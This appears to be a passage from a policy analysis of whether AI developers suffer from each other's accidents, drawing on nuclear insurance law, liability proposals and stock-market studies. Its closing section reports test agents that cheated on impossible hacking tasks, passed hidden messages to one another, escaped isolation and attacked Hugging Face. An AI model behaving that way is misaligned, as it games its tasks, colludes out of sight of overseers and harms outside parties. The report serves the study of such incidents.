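None of these failures was a disaster, and Amodei acknowledges that the Hugging Face breach hurt nobody and did very little economic damage. Washington's lenience in 2026 is therefore a poor guide to how it would act after an accident that killed people. Trout briefly examined the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and found that the government gave the companies responsible quite limited help, though they relied on government emergency services and funds.

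### Why rivals sign the same statements

Developers keep making joint promises about safety, which is puzzling if they mainly want to beat one another. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with OpenAI's president. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that each company should have: monitoring of its models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

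Signing the accord committed companies to little. It creates no legal requirements, and Trump called it only "morally binding". A company that refused to sign would have had to do so in front of the president and its competitors. Koonin mentions another joint statement that committed its signatories to even less, an open letter in which leading AI executives asked for stricter regulation of DNA sequences, which criminals could use to make pathogens. The letter did not address whether biosecurity rules should apply to AI companies.

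Rivals may also support a joint slowdown for competitive reasons. Karpf notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal to slow AI development. A company that is behind gains if the leader slows down, and a leader gains if the others stop catching up. All of them would save money. Albergotti (2026) suggests in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that a costly race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. This explanation is hard to test because it fits whatever a company does, whether it is ahead or behind.

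Nvidia fits the rivalry view least well because it sells chips to many competing developers. It gains little when customers move from one developer to another, and it loses if the whole market shrinks. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the signing, "Safety is how trust is earned." He has a clearer financial reason than the developers do to care about an accident at any of them.

A better test of whether developers feel exposed to one another's accidents is whether they will pay for each other's safety or let each other inspect them. The nuclear utilities did both through INPO. All four layers of the accord concern a company's control of its own models, and none gives one developer the right to inspect another.

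## The view that shared exposure has to be created by law or insurance

A government can make companies depend on one another's safety even where the market does not. In the four-firm example, a developer gained 40 in new business from a competitor's accident and lost 30 through spillover, for a net gain of 10. If a law also made it pay 15 towards the victims' losses, it would lose 5 overall. It would then expect to lose 0.3 a year from accidents at the other three firms, instead of gaining 0.6, and would have a financial reason to prevent them.

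Trout holds a moderate version of this view. He thinks AI developers already share a reputation but probably won't do enough to protect it without legal pressure. Devanney holds a stronger version about nuclear power. He attributes the operators' dependence on one another entirely to the Price-Anderson Act, which he calls a "suicide pact". The strength of his argument depends largely on how much the Act could have cost the operators.

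### What a nuclear operator would owe

When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, insurers would cover only $60 million of damage from a nuclear accident, and companies did not want to build reactors while larger claims could ruin them. The government promised to pay up to $500 million more, and the Act capped liability at the combined $560 million, as Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues explain in *The Price-Anderson Act* (2021), a report for the NRC. For large reactors, the industry has since taken over the government's share.

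The first layer of that money is ordinary insurance. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site must carry $500 million of cover for harm to the public, which it buys from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. The average site paid about $1.5 million for this cover in 2025. It pays for injuries, damaged property and evacuees' living expenses.

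Congress added the second layer in 1975. If an accident causes more than $500 million of damage, every operator must pay an equal share of the excess for each large reactor it owns. The scheme now covers 95 reactors, and operators can owe up to about $158 million for each, or about $15 billion in all. A 5 per cent surcharge can raise the maximum to $165.9 million a reactor. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that an operator need not pay more than $24.7 million a year per reactor, so paying the maximum would take nearly seven years.

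Suppose an accident at one plant causes $8 billion of damage to the public. The plant's insurers pay the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors split the remaining $7.5 billion, at about $79 million per reactor. A company with three reactors on the other side of the country would owe about $237 million. It could spread this over four years, paying no more than $74 million in any year. The owner of the reactor that had the accident would owe the same $79 million for it, and owners of well-run reactors would get no discount.

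The Act also limits how far operators are exposed to one another. Once the two layers run out, at about $16.3 billion, the industry owes nothing more and Congress decides whether to help the remaining victims. Critics call this cap a subsidy because some accidents could cost far more. Arceneaux and colleagues collected operators' own estimates of the worst accidents their plants could have, and found that the damage outside the plant ranged from about $6 billion to $57 billion.

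Separate insurance covers damage to the plants themselves. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, and the NRC afterwards began requiring operators to insure against such costs. Each site must now carry at least $1.06 billion of this cover, which is sold only by the utilities' own mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). NEIL's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2014) for the South Texas plant set a yearly premium of $4.785 million and allowed a further charge of up to ten times that amount, so members can end up paying for each other's losses.

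NEIL normally requires INPO membership and bases its premiums partly on INPO's inspections, so a careless operator pays more every year, even without an accident. By contrast, the second layer of Price-Anderson costs operators nothing until one of them has a very bad accident.

### A shared liability that did not prevent Three Mile Island

The strongest evidence against this view is that the second layer already existed in 1979. Operators had been insuring one another against large accidents for more than three years, yet they had no joint body to inspect their plants or pass on the warning from Davis-Besse. If shared liability were enough to make companies police one another, the operators should have started doing so in 1976.

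Trout admits this in a footnote. He says this was because operators would pay for the second layer only after an accident, so it gave them no regular bill to reduce by being careful. He writes that they did not create a mutual or an effective self-regulatory body until they had experienced a catastrophe and begun paying premiums in advance.

Trout also thinks it matters who owns the insurer. American Nuclear Insurers, which covered Three Mile Island before the accident, is owned by insurance companies. A mutual is owned by its customers, so they keep the money they save by preventing accidents. They also know the business well enough to notice when another member is hiding something, and they can put pressure on that member. Trout finds that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers making an industry safer involve mutuals. But the nuclear industry got its mutual, its advance premiums and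 the scare from Three Mile Island at about the same time, so we can't tell from its history which of them made it safer.

A simpler explanation is that the sum was small. Arceneaux and colleagues record that the 1975 law limited each operator's share to $5 million per reactor, and that the federal government continued to cover part of the risk until 1982. A utility stood to lose far more from a halt in licensing. Congress did not raise the limit to $63 million until 1988. The failure of the second layer before Three Mile Island is therefore good evidence that a small shared liability does little, but much weaker evidence about the effect of a large one.

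The same figures are a problem for Devanney's view that operators founded INPO because the accident belatedly alerted them to this liability. He points out that no law or presidential order required them to do so. The delay is believable, since people often ignore a remote liability until something reminds them of it. But the operators would have realised only that a disaster elsewhere could cost them $5 million a reactor. Three Mile Island itself cost them nothing under the scheme, because claims and legal costs eventually came to about $71 million, roughly half of what the first layer then held. No accident has reached the second layer since.

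Devanney also says that a large release of radiation could lead to a trillion dollars in claims. The Act would have protected operators from nearly all of that. They may have feared that Congress would change the terms after a disaster, but that fear concerns politics more than the payments already agreed.

Pooled liability explains why INPO later became strong better than it explains why INPO was founded. The most an operator can owe is now more than thirty times the 1975 figure, before adjusting for inflation, and a plant that left INPO would have trouble getting insurance. Even so, the expected cost of the second layer is low. Arceneaux and colleagues put the chance of an accident that damages a reactor's core at 5 per cent over ten years. If that figure is for the whole industry, and if every such accident used up the entire second layer, an operator would expect to lose about $830,000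 a year per reactor, less than the roughly $1.1 million a year that a site with one reactor pays for its ordinary liability insurance. The actual expected loss must be lower, because the core at Three Mile Island partly melted and the liability did not exceed the first layer.

### Proposals for AI developers

Trout wants a law that makes frontier AI developers buy insurance against catastrophes, preferably from a mutual insurer they own together. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, would instead make the other developers pay any damages that the developer responsible for a catastrophe could not pay. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, wants Congress to make frontier developers join a self-regulatory organisation that writes and enforces safety rules under a federal agency. Friedman and Thomas were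 both law students when they published these proposals on the legal website Lawfare.

| | Trout | Friedman | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Each developer pays premiums; members of a mutual also cover each other's losses | The other developers | Members pay fees; a member that breaks a rule may pay a fine |
| What triggers payment | Premiums fall due every year, and the insurer pays out after a catastrophe the policy covers | Damage greater than the responsible developer can pay, or than some other threshold | Fees fall due regularly, and fines follow a broken rule even if nobody is hurt |
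| Who inspects | The insurer | Other developers, or auditors they agree on | The organisation's staff or outside auditors |

### Trout's insurance mandate

Trout first describes an insurance mandate that he thinks would fail. It would cover many AI companies and many kinds of harm, but require only about $100 million of insurance. Insurers would sell policies that excluded the worst disasters and wait to see what claims came in. Google could satisfy the law through a "pure captive", an insurer it owns that insures nobody else, so no outsider would have money at stake in its safety.

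His preferred mandate would apply to only a few frontier developers. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or an attack with a biological weapon. The law would ban pure captives and require an insurer with a high financial rating.

No insurer currently sells such insurance. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover, for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 per cent of that amount, but that few or none would go much beyond $500 million. He proposes that the government encourage the developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers cover them jointly, at a higher price, if they do not. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members, as INPO does, and developers would be able to vote on who ran it.

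At a rate of 10 per cent, a $2 billion policy would cost a developer $200 million a year. Trout thinks the largest developers could afford such premiums. But if only four belonged to the mutual, it would take two and a half years to collect enough for one full claim. NEIL is much better placed, since it aims to keep enough money to cover two full-limit losses, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024). A new AI mutual would need to buy insurance of its own or keep the right to demand more from its members after an accident. If it relied on its members, a $2 billion claim in the first year would require them to pay another $1.2 billion, or $300 million each.

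The main objection is that nobody knows what to charge for insurance against a kind of disaster that has never happened. Trout discusses two legal scholars, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who expect insurers to find it very hard to judge how risky a particular AI company is. He also found that insurers had priced other catastrophes fairly well when they had thought about the danger beforehand, even with little data, but were unprepared for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the business closures of the Covid-19 pandemic. His examples of success include nuclear power, but that is weaker evidence than it seems, because the price of insurance against very rare disasters will look right for as long as none occurs.

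Trout has two answers. An insurer that can't set an accurate price can still refuse to cover a developer unless it takes certain precautions, as insurers against hacking often require customers to use more than a password. It can also base the price on things that are easy to check, such as a company's size and where customers use its products. Pricing this way gives developers a reason to do less of a risky activity but not to do it more carefully, because a careful developer pays as much as a careless one of the same size with the same customers. To encourage care, the mutual would have to rely on the conditions it sets for coverage and on pressure from its members.

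Those members might not want to raise standards. Under the law of negligence, a court usually decides whether a company was careless by comparing it with others in its industry. A mutual that insured every frontier developer could therefore save money by keeping everyone's standards low. Trout recommends strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was not careless. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), recommended that the liability also be limited and fall on the developer alone, as it does on the operator in nuclear power. Tsalidis has since drafted a model bill for American states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), which would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes.

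### Friedman's shared residual liability

Friedman's scheme avoids most of the pricing problem because nobody has to price a catastrophe before it happens. It resembles the second layer of Price-Anderson, although he took the idea from state funds that make insurance companies pay the claims of a bankrupt competitor.

Under Friedman's proposal, if a developer's model caused $100 billion of damage and the developer could pay only $40 billion, the other developers would have to pay the remaining $60 billion. He would divide it according to each developer's risk, using a formula that might include its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. If there were three other developers with risk scores of 50, 30 and 20, they would pay $30 billion, $18 billion and $12 billion. He expects the prospect of these bills to make developers watch each other, agree on audits and share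 safety tools. He also expects them to form mutuals voluntarily, as many large American law firms have done although they compete for clients.

Trout doubts that Friedman's proposal would be enough, because nuclear operators faced a similar liability from 1975 and did not form a mutual until after Three Mile Island. But they risked $5 million per reactor, while an AI developer might risk billions and so would have a much stronger reason to act early. The proposal therefore has a better chance of working than the nuclear precedent suggests, provided that developers believe courts would make them pay.

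The formula is a bigger weakness. Friedman says that developers could reduce their share by becoming safer, but the inputs he suggests mostly measure size. A large developer that spent heavily on precautions could owe more than a small, reckless one. A formula that rewarded precautions would have to measure how well they work, which insurers also find difficult.

Friedman gives most attention to moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear the cost. His simplest remedy is to make the responsible developer spend everything it has before the others pay. This would make the exposure uneven, because Google's parent company could pay for a very large accident by itself. Smaller developers would seldom owe anything for Google's mistakes, while Google would often be the one with money left to pay for theirs. Making the others pay above a fixed threshold, like the $500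 million in nuclear power, would expose developers to each other more evenly. Friedman considers that too, partly because he thinks it might sometimes be dangerous to let a developer fail and have a less scrupulous company buy what remains.

Some catastrophes would bankrupt every AI developer. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, more than any group of AI companies could pay. Once the damage exceeds the industry's total assets, developers lose nothing more if the disaster is worse. Friedman acknowledges that shared liability would also have little effect if courts rarely found the developer that had the accident liable.

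Other bills that spread liability would not necessarily make competitors responsible for each other. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) proposes joint and several liability along the "AI value chain", so a victim could recover the full amount from any company found liable. A developer could have to pay the damages owed by a business that built a product on its model, or the reverse, but Anthropic would not have to pay those owed by OpenAI.

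### Thomas's compulsory self-regulatory organisation

Thomas thinks paying for damage afterwards is the wrong approach to disasters that money can't repair. His model is FINRA, which regulates more than 3,000 competing American brokers. The brokers have to belong to FINRA and they fund it, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves its rules and can change them.

Under his proposal, Congress would create a similar agency for AI and require every developer above certain thresholds to join a self-regulatory organisation, which he suggests building from the Frontier Model Forum. Each member would have a seat on the organisation's board alongside independent directors, and the agency would have the final say on rules and penalties. If a new model scored above a set level on a test of its ability to help make biological weapons, its developer would have to run further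 tests before releasing it. If the developer released the model without running them, the organisation could suspend the model and fine the company, or in an extreme case stop the company from operating.

Thomas's organisation could work without anyone estimating the cost of a catastrophe, though someone would still have to know which tests matter. It also does not require developers to suffer from each other's accidents. It could enforce the kind of rule that would have helped both developers in the earlier example about testing. It would not create shared exposure, because a member that ignored a competitor's lapses would still lose nothing.

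The main objection is that the companies would help write their own rules, and might make them lenient or use them to keep out competitors. Thomas expects about a dozen members, each with great political influence. To prevent such abuses, he relies on independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. He also argues that following the rules would cost little for companies that already spend billions on a model. FINRA failed to catch Bernie Madoff's fraud, which gives some reason for caution, but Thomas replies that a dozen developers would be much easier to watch than thousands of brokers.

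He also argues against relying on insurance by pointing out that insurers cover a nuclear site for only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner. But he wrongly says that the government provides the next tier. The operators provide it by promising to pay for one another's accidents, and these promises make up about 97 per cent of the money available after one. Nuclear power is therefore a better precedent for shared liability than he allows, although no accident has yet tested whether the operators would pay.

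A law could also make developers depend on each other by giving them a benefit they could all lose together. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the law protect developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models if they choose to be certified by a private body. Thomas points out that one developer's lapse could lead the government to withdraw its approval of that body, and every developer it certified would then lose the protection. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, also suggest limiting liability as a reward for meeting safety standards.

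That threat is more like the 1979 licensing pause than an insurance bill, and making it would not require anyone to estimate the cost of a catastrophe. Its weakness, as Thomas notes, is that Ball would allow several bodies to compete, some with very few members. A developer in a body of two or three would have little to fear from mistakes made by developers outside it.

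## How far accidents have hurt competitors in other industries

In the four-firm example, an accident at one developer hurt the others if the spillover was larger than their gain from substitution, and helped them if it was smaller. Economists have measured this net effect in other industries since the 1980s, mostly from share prices.

Their usual method is the event study. From prices before an accident, they work out how a company's shares normally move with the stock market, and so what return the shares should have earned in the days afterwards. The abnormal return is the difference:

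abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a and b describe how the shares behaved before the accident. Suppose a is zero and b is 0.6. If the market rises by 1 per cent on the day after an accident and the shares fall by 1.4 per cent, the abnormal return is −2 per cent. Economists usually add up the abnormal returns over several days, because investors take time to learn what happened.

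For a company that didn't have the accident, the abnormal return is investors' estimate of the gain from substitution minus the loss from spillover. A figure near zero could mean that both effects are small or that two large effects cancel out.

### Utilities after Three Mile Island

Utilities had little to gain in 1979 from customers switching away from a competitor, so spillover from the Three Mile Island accident should be easy to see in their share prices. *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Utility Bond Risk Premia* (Barrett, Heuson and Kolb, 1986) describes a dramatic effect on the shares of General Public Utilities, which owned the plant, and on returns throughout the electricity industry. According to *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008), Hill and Schneeweis found in 1983 that a portfolio of all electric utility shares had lost value.

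*A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island* cites earlier research that found share prices fell further at utilities with more nuclear capacity. It also reports larger losses at nuclear utilities already in trouble with the NRC and at those with reactors close to cities. Investors therefore distinguished between utilities to some extent, even if households could not. They may have been guessing which utilities regulators and protesters would target next.

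It is hard to say how much of the fall was due to the accident. *Investigation into the risk perceptions of investors* points out that two weeks before the accident, the NRC had ordered five other plants to shut while it re-examined their safety standards, so investors may already have been nervous. In *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1983), Bowen, Castanias and Daley estimated the effect on the industry by adding up abnormal returns, but *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* questions that method.

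Nuclear utilities do not seem to have paid much more to raise money after the accident. *The Impact of "Three Mile Island" upon Electric Utilities' Cost of Capital* compares their betas before and after it. A share's beta is the b in the formula above, and in standard finance theory it determines the return that investors demand. The shares became more volatile but followed the market less closely, which left their betas about the same. This is consistent with the fall in prices, because a company can lose value once and then pay investors the same rate as before. Davidson and Thornton (1985), in *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Stock Returns*, also found no significant loss for shareholders of insurance companies belonging to American Nuclear Insurers, which is unsurprising given how small the claims were.

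Regulation did more lasting damage. In *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (1995), Rust and Rothwell treat the accident as a sudden and permanent increase in the NRC's regulation of American plants. They add that state and local commissions became more likely to stop utilities from recovering their operating costs from customers. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke says he thinks the NRC's power to demand design changes in half-built plants raised costs more than any other regulatory instrument of the period. A utility that had done nothing wrong could therefore face higher costs and be less able to pass them on.

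### Reactor orders had already collapsed

The end of orders for new reactors is much weaker evidence of spillover. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, but only 13 from 1975 to 1978, or about three a year. More than nine-tenths of the fall in yearly orders therefore came before the accident at Three Mile Island. Barnett and King write that public concern after the accident kept regulators from approving new plants, but regulators can only approve plants that utilities ask to build, and utilities then ordered none for about three decades.

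Benson (2021), in *Three Essays on the Political Economy of Nuclear Power*, found that reactors had come to take longer to build in Western countries generally, not only in the United States, while construction in East Asia stayed comparatively quick. He suspected that countries with stronger local governments built more slowly, but this pattern did not hold in all of his checks.

The accident may still have prevented a recovery. The delays and new requirements that followed cost the most for utilities that had already spent heavily on unfinished plants. But Zimmerman (1983) was right to warn in *The Valuation of Nuclear Power in The Post-Three Mile Island Era* that people's impression of great damage to the industry rested on little systematic evidence.

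### Germany and Japan after Fukushima

The Fukushima accident of March 2011 more obviously affected companies that were not involved. Japan had 54 reactors, six of them at the damaged plant. Operators elsewhere could not restart reactors they had stopped for routine inspections, and by May 2012 no reactor in Japan was running. Two restarted that summer, but from September 2013 to August 2015 Japan again had no nuclear power. Utilities hundreds of miles from Fukushima had to buy imported fuel instead.

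In Germany the accident led the government to reverse a decision it had only just made. In the autumn of 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's reactors by an average of 12 years. Within days of the accident it ordered the seven oldest to stop, and the following summer parliament set 2022 as the deadline for closing them all. The last three closed in April 2023. Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* recounts how protests had long held back nuclear power in Western Europe, but the timing makes it hard to argue that German utilities would have lost their reactors anyway. In 2021 the state agreed to pay four of the utilities about €2.4 billion, a small part of their loss.

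The Fukushima accident hurt American operators less than German ones. The NRC required safety improvements but let American plants keep running, and in February 2012 it approved two new reactors in Georgia. The difference came from how each government chose to respond, not from how closely its reactors resembled those that failed. More than twenty American reactors had the same type of containment as the failed reactors, while most German reactors were of a different type.

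### Chemical companies after Bhopal

On 3 December 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Barnett and King asked whether the disaster had made chemical companies more vulnerable to one another's accidents, including much smaller ones.

They searched newspapers from 1980 to 2000 and found 359 possible accidents, of which they could use 92. They left out accidents that injured nobody, because these were too minor to affect even the responsible company's shares, and Bhopal, because it was so extreme. Their sample contained 735 companies with chemical operations. For each accident, they measured the five-day abnormal returns of the companies not responsible for it, which gave them 30,751 observations.

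An average accident, which injured three or four workers, cost the responsible company about 1.4 per cent of its value. If a worker died, the company lost another 2.6 per cent. Other companies with a plant in the same branch of the industry lost about 0.15 per cent, and a further 0.83 per cent after a death. Companies in other branches did about 0.9 percentage points better than those in the same branch. The average return across all observations was slightly positive, at 0.14 per cent, so a typical accident did no visible harm to the typical chemical company.

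Bhopal made later accidents more costly for competitors. An average accident cost other companies in the same branch about 0.3 per cent before Bhopal and about 1.1 per cent between Bhopal and the end of 1989. A communications director at Monsanto complained that every chemical incident had become a national story. Insurers grew warier of the whole industry, and one broker said that Bhopal had given them "an excuse to say no" even to companies whose operations posed no danger to the public.

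These figures allow a rough comparison of a bystander's loss with that of the company responsible. Over the whole period, the bystander's loss was about 11 per cent of the responsible company's (0.15 per cent against 1.4 per cent). That ratio would be high enough to make twenty-six nuclear utilities worry more about each other's accidents than about their own, but not four AI developers, for whom the threshold was a third. In the years just after Bhopal, the ratio was nearer 80 per cent, well above the threshold for either group. The comparison is crude because companies differ in size and the 1.4 per cent is an average over all 21 years.

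Chemical companies responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which their trade association made a condition of membership from 1990. Members promised to follow codes of conduct, the first of which covered informing local communities and planning for emergencies. They gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising. After the programme began, the average loss from an accident to other companies in the same branch became negligible.

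Barnett and King tried to rule out that investors had simply forgotten Bhopal. Adding the time since the disaster to their calculations explained nothing further. They also found that the improvement came from member companies' accidents doing less harm to other firms. Before the programme, an accident at a company in the trade association had hurt other firms about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident elsewhere, and the programme more than cancelled this difference. Non-members, who had paid nothing, benefited from the reduced harm as much as members did.

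Barnett and King think Responsible Care most likely worked by improving communication. If residents already know what a plant makes and what could go wrong there, they learn little from a small leak. The programme does not seem to have worked by making members cleaner. King and Lenox found in 2000, as Barnett and King report, that members were not reducing their pollution any faster than non-members. The programme had no outside inspectors at the time, and companies largely reported on themselves. Pollution is not the same as accidents, though, so members may have become safer in ways that King and Lenox did not measure.

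This complicates the lesson people draw from INPO. An industry that suffers from its members' accidents can reduce the number of accidents, or it can reassure the public so that each accident costs less. Reassuring the public is cheaper, and it weakens the financial reason to reduce accidents. Barnett and King think executives feared another disaster on the scale of Bhopal, and they do not claim that the small losses they measured led companies to set up Responsible Care.

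### Airlines and aircraft makers

Airlines are a closer match for AI developers than utilities are, because they compete for the same customers. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, found a way to separate the passengers who switch to another airline from those who stop flying. For each airline that had not crashed, they measured how far its markets overlapped with those of the airline that had. They then fitted a line to the abnormal returns:

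abnormal return = s + m × overlap

An airline with no overlap can't pick up passengers from the airline that crashed, so s measures the loss from spillover and m measures the gain from switching. Bosch and colleagues found evidence of both. If s were −1 per cent and m were 2 per cent, an airline would lose from the crash when less than half of its business overlapped with the other's, and gain when more than half did.

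Their sample of 22 crashes was small, according to *From Airplane Crash to Stock Price Crash* (Spruit, 2016), a master's thesis that compares the research on this subject. *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?* (Ho, Qiu and Tang, 2013) used 113 crashes and grouped them by number of deaths. The share price of the airline that crashed fell by an average of 1.6 per cent on the day. The table gives Spruit's figures for its rivals.

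| Deaths in the crash | Cumulative abnormal return of rival airlines |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | Gained 1.3 per cent over 10 days, and had kept the gain after 25 |
| 10 to 99 | Lost between 0.5 and 1.4 per cent, over periods of 2 to 25 days |
| 100 or more | Lost 1.0 per cent by the next day and 0.8 per cent over 4 days |

Rivals therefore profited from small accidents and lost from large ones, which fits the four-firm example. But the loss did not keep growing with the number of deaths. Crashes that killed 10 to 99 people had a longer measurable effect on rivals than deadlier ones. Spruit's own analysis of crashes from 1962 to 2016 also found that the effect on other airlines depended on the number of deaths.

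Passenger numbers are less encouraging for rivals. Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* reviews two studies of how passengers responded to crashes. In the United States between 1960 and 1985, an airline that crashed lost the equivalent of 10 to 15 per cent of one month's traffic. In Taiwan between 1981 and 1999, it lost about 22 per cent of its monthly traffic for two and a half months, and traffic on other airlines temporarily fell by 5 per cent. Some Taiwanese passengers may have changed airlines, but more seem to have stopped flying.

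Savage thinks passengers can recognise an airline with a notoriously bad record but can't rank the ordinary ones. Crashes are too rare to reveal much about any one airline, and many have such unusual causes that it is unclear whether the airline was at fault. Airlines seldom advertise their safety records, partly because doing so would remind customers that flying can be dangerous. Anthropic, by contrast, has made safety part of its brand.

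The effect on competitors also depends on the size of the companies. *Mutual forbearance, representativeness heuristic and airline safety* covers American crashes from 1984 to 1997. When a large airline crashed, its passengers did not switch to other large airlines, but small airlines lost passengers. Travellers may have reasoned that if a large airline could crash, a small one was even riskier. Yet when a small airline crashed, other small airlines raised their fares, perhaps because they expected to gain its customers.

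Substitution is clearest among aircraft manufacturers. Cró, Moutinho and Martins (2025), in *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing*, studied eight events in the first half of 2024, none of them fatal. They included the loss of a door panel from an Alaska Airlines plane in mid-air and a critical report from American safety investigators. Boeing's shares lost an average of 3.7 per cent over three days, while Airbus's gained 2.1 per cent and Embraer's 2.5 per cent. After the door panel came off, Boeing's lost 11 per cent in just over a week and Airbus's gained 8.5 per cent. Three of the events fell within five days of one another in March, so some price movements were counted more than once, but the competitors' gains remained significant in statistical tests designed for this problem.

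Boeing's customers fared worse than its competitors. Airlines as a whole showed no significant change in value, but those with many Boeing aircraft lost value and those with few gained. *Guilt through association* reports a similar effect after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, when airlines that flew only Boeings suffered. Ryanair could not replace its fleet quickly, and companies that have built their products around one AI developer's model might also struggle to replace it. An accident at that developer could hurt them more than it hurt the developer's rivals.

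### Cruise and Waymo

The closest case to frontier AI involves two companies whose AI drives cars. In August 2023, California allowed both Cruise, owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a woman there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

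Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country, its chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped paying for the robotaxi business.

Waymo kept its permits after Cruise's accident. In March 2024, California let it extend paid rides to Los Angeles and to the peninsula south of San Francisco, although local officials objected. Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 250,000 by April 2025. Much of this growth came from other cities and from people who had never used Cruise, so not all of it was due to riders switching from Cruise. The accident did not stop Waymo from growing, and it removed Waymo's main competitor in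 San Francisco.

Regulators did make demands of Waymo, mostly because of what its own cars had done. In February 2024, Waymo recalled the software in 444 cars after two of them hit the same towed truck in Phoenix. In May, federal regulators opened an investigation into the company after 22 reports of collisions or possible traffic violations. A California law passed later that year allows police to issue notices to companies whose driverless cars break traffic rules. The law affects the whole industry, but people were already complaining about driverless cars blocking streets and fire engines before the Cruise collision.

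Cruise's accident did not hurt Waymo, even though Waymo shared a city, a regulator and a basic technology with Cruise. The regulator complained specifically that Cruise had not been open about what happened, and it could suspend one company's permits in response. However, one injury is a small accident by the standards of the airline studies, and Waymo might have fared worse if a driverless car had killed a crowd of people.

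### When competitors lose and when they gain

Companies that make the same thing are more easily blamed for one another's failures, but they can also more easily take one another's customers. In chemicals, blame had the stronger effect, and companies in the same branch as the one that had the accident lost most. Among airlines, the competitors whose business overlapped most with that of the airline involved did best. Similarity therefore predicts harm to competitors only when an accident seems to expose a fault that the companies share. Investors evidently thought that Boeing's problems came from its own factories, so they had no reason to doubt Airbus. By Amodei's account, AI developers do share faults, so an accident at one of them is more likely than a loose door panel at Boeing to hurt the whole industry.

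The effects of a shared regulator are also harder to predict than the nuclear example implies. The NRC stopped issuing licenses altogether, while California suspended only Cruise. Barnett and King suggest that governments punish whole industries when they can't tell who is at fault, or when one rule for everybody is easier to run. For instance, the government couldn't establish which companies had filled America's toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers for the clean-up. An AI accident with an obvious culprit would allow a narrower response, but that might not be possible if criminals had planned an attack with help from several companies' models.

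Spillover should be smaller when the public can tell companies apart, but a well-known brand does not always protect a company. People can recognise a brand without knowing whether its products have the same defect. Barnett and King cite earlier research which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more value than the company making the recall, although drivers could easily tell the three apart. The same research found that a drug recall reduced the value of 50 rival drug companies by about 1 per cent.

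The number of people hurt seems to matter more consistently. Deaths increased the harm to other chemical companies and turned rival airlines' gains into losses. On this evidence, a modest accident at an AI developer would probably help its competitors, but one that killed many people would probably harm them.

A disaster can make an industry's later, smaller accidents more harmful to competitors. After Bhopal, chemical companies lost more than three times as much from one another's ordinary accidents as they had before. If AI developers had a disaster of their own, small failures at one developer that had once sent customers to its competitors might begin to cost all of them money.

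## What the AI incidents of 2026 did to developers that were not involved

No AI developer has had a disaster on the scale of Bhopal, but several had smaller accidents in the summer of 2026. In the best known, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face. The damage was slight, but OpenAI's competitors were selling similar products to the same customers, so how they fared afterwards is the first direct evidence of whether AI developers lose or gain from one another's accidents.

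### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task on its own.) Each agent had to break into a program and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI ran the test without many of the safeguards that protect its public products, to find out what the models could do. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another.

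Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat, and some found a way to leave each other messages. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spend six days at the company investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

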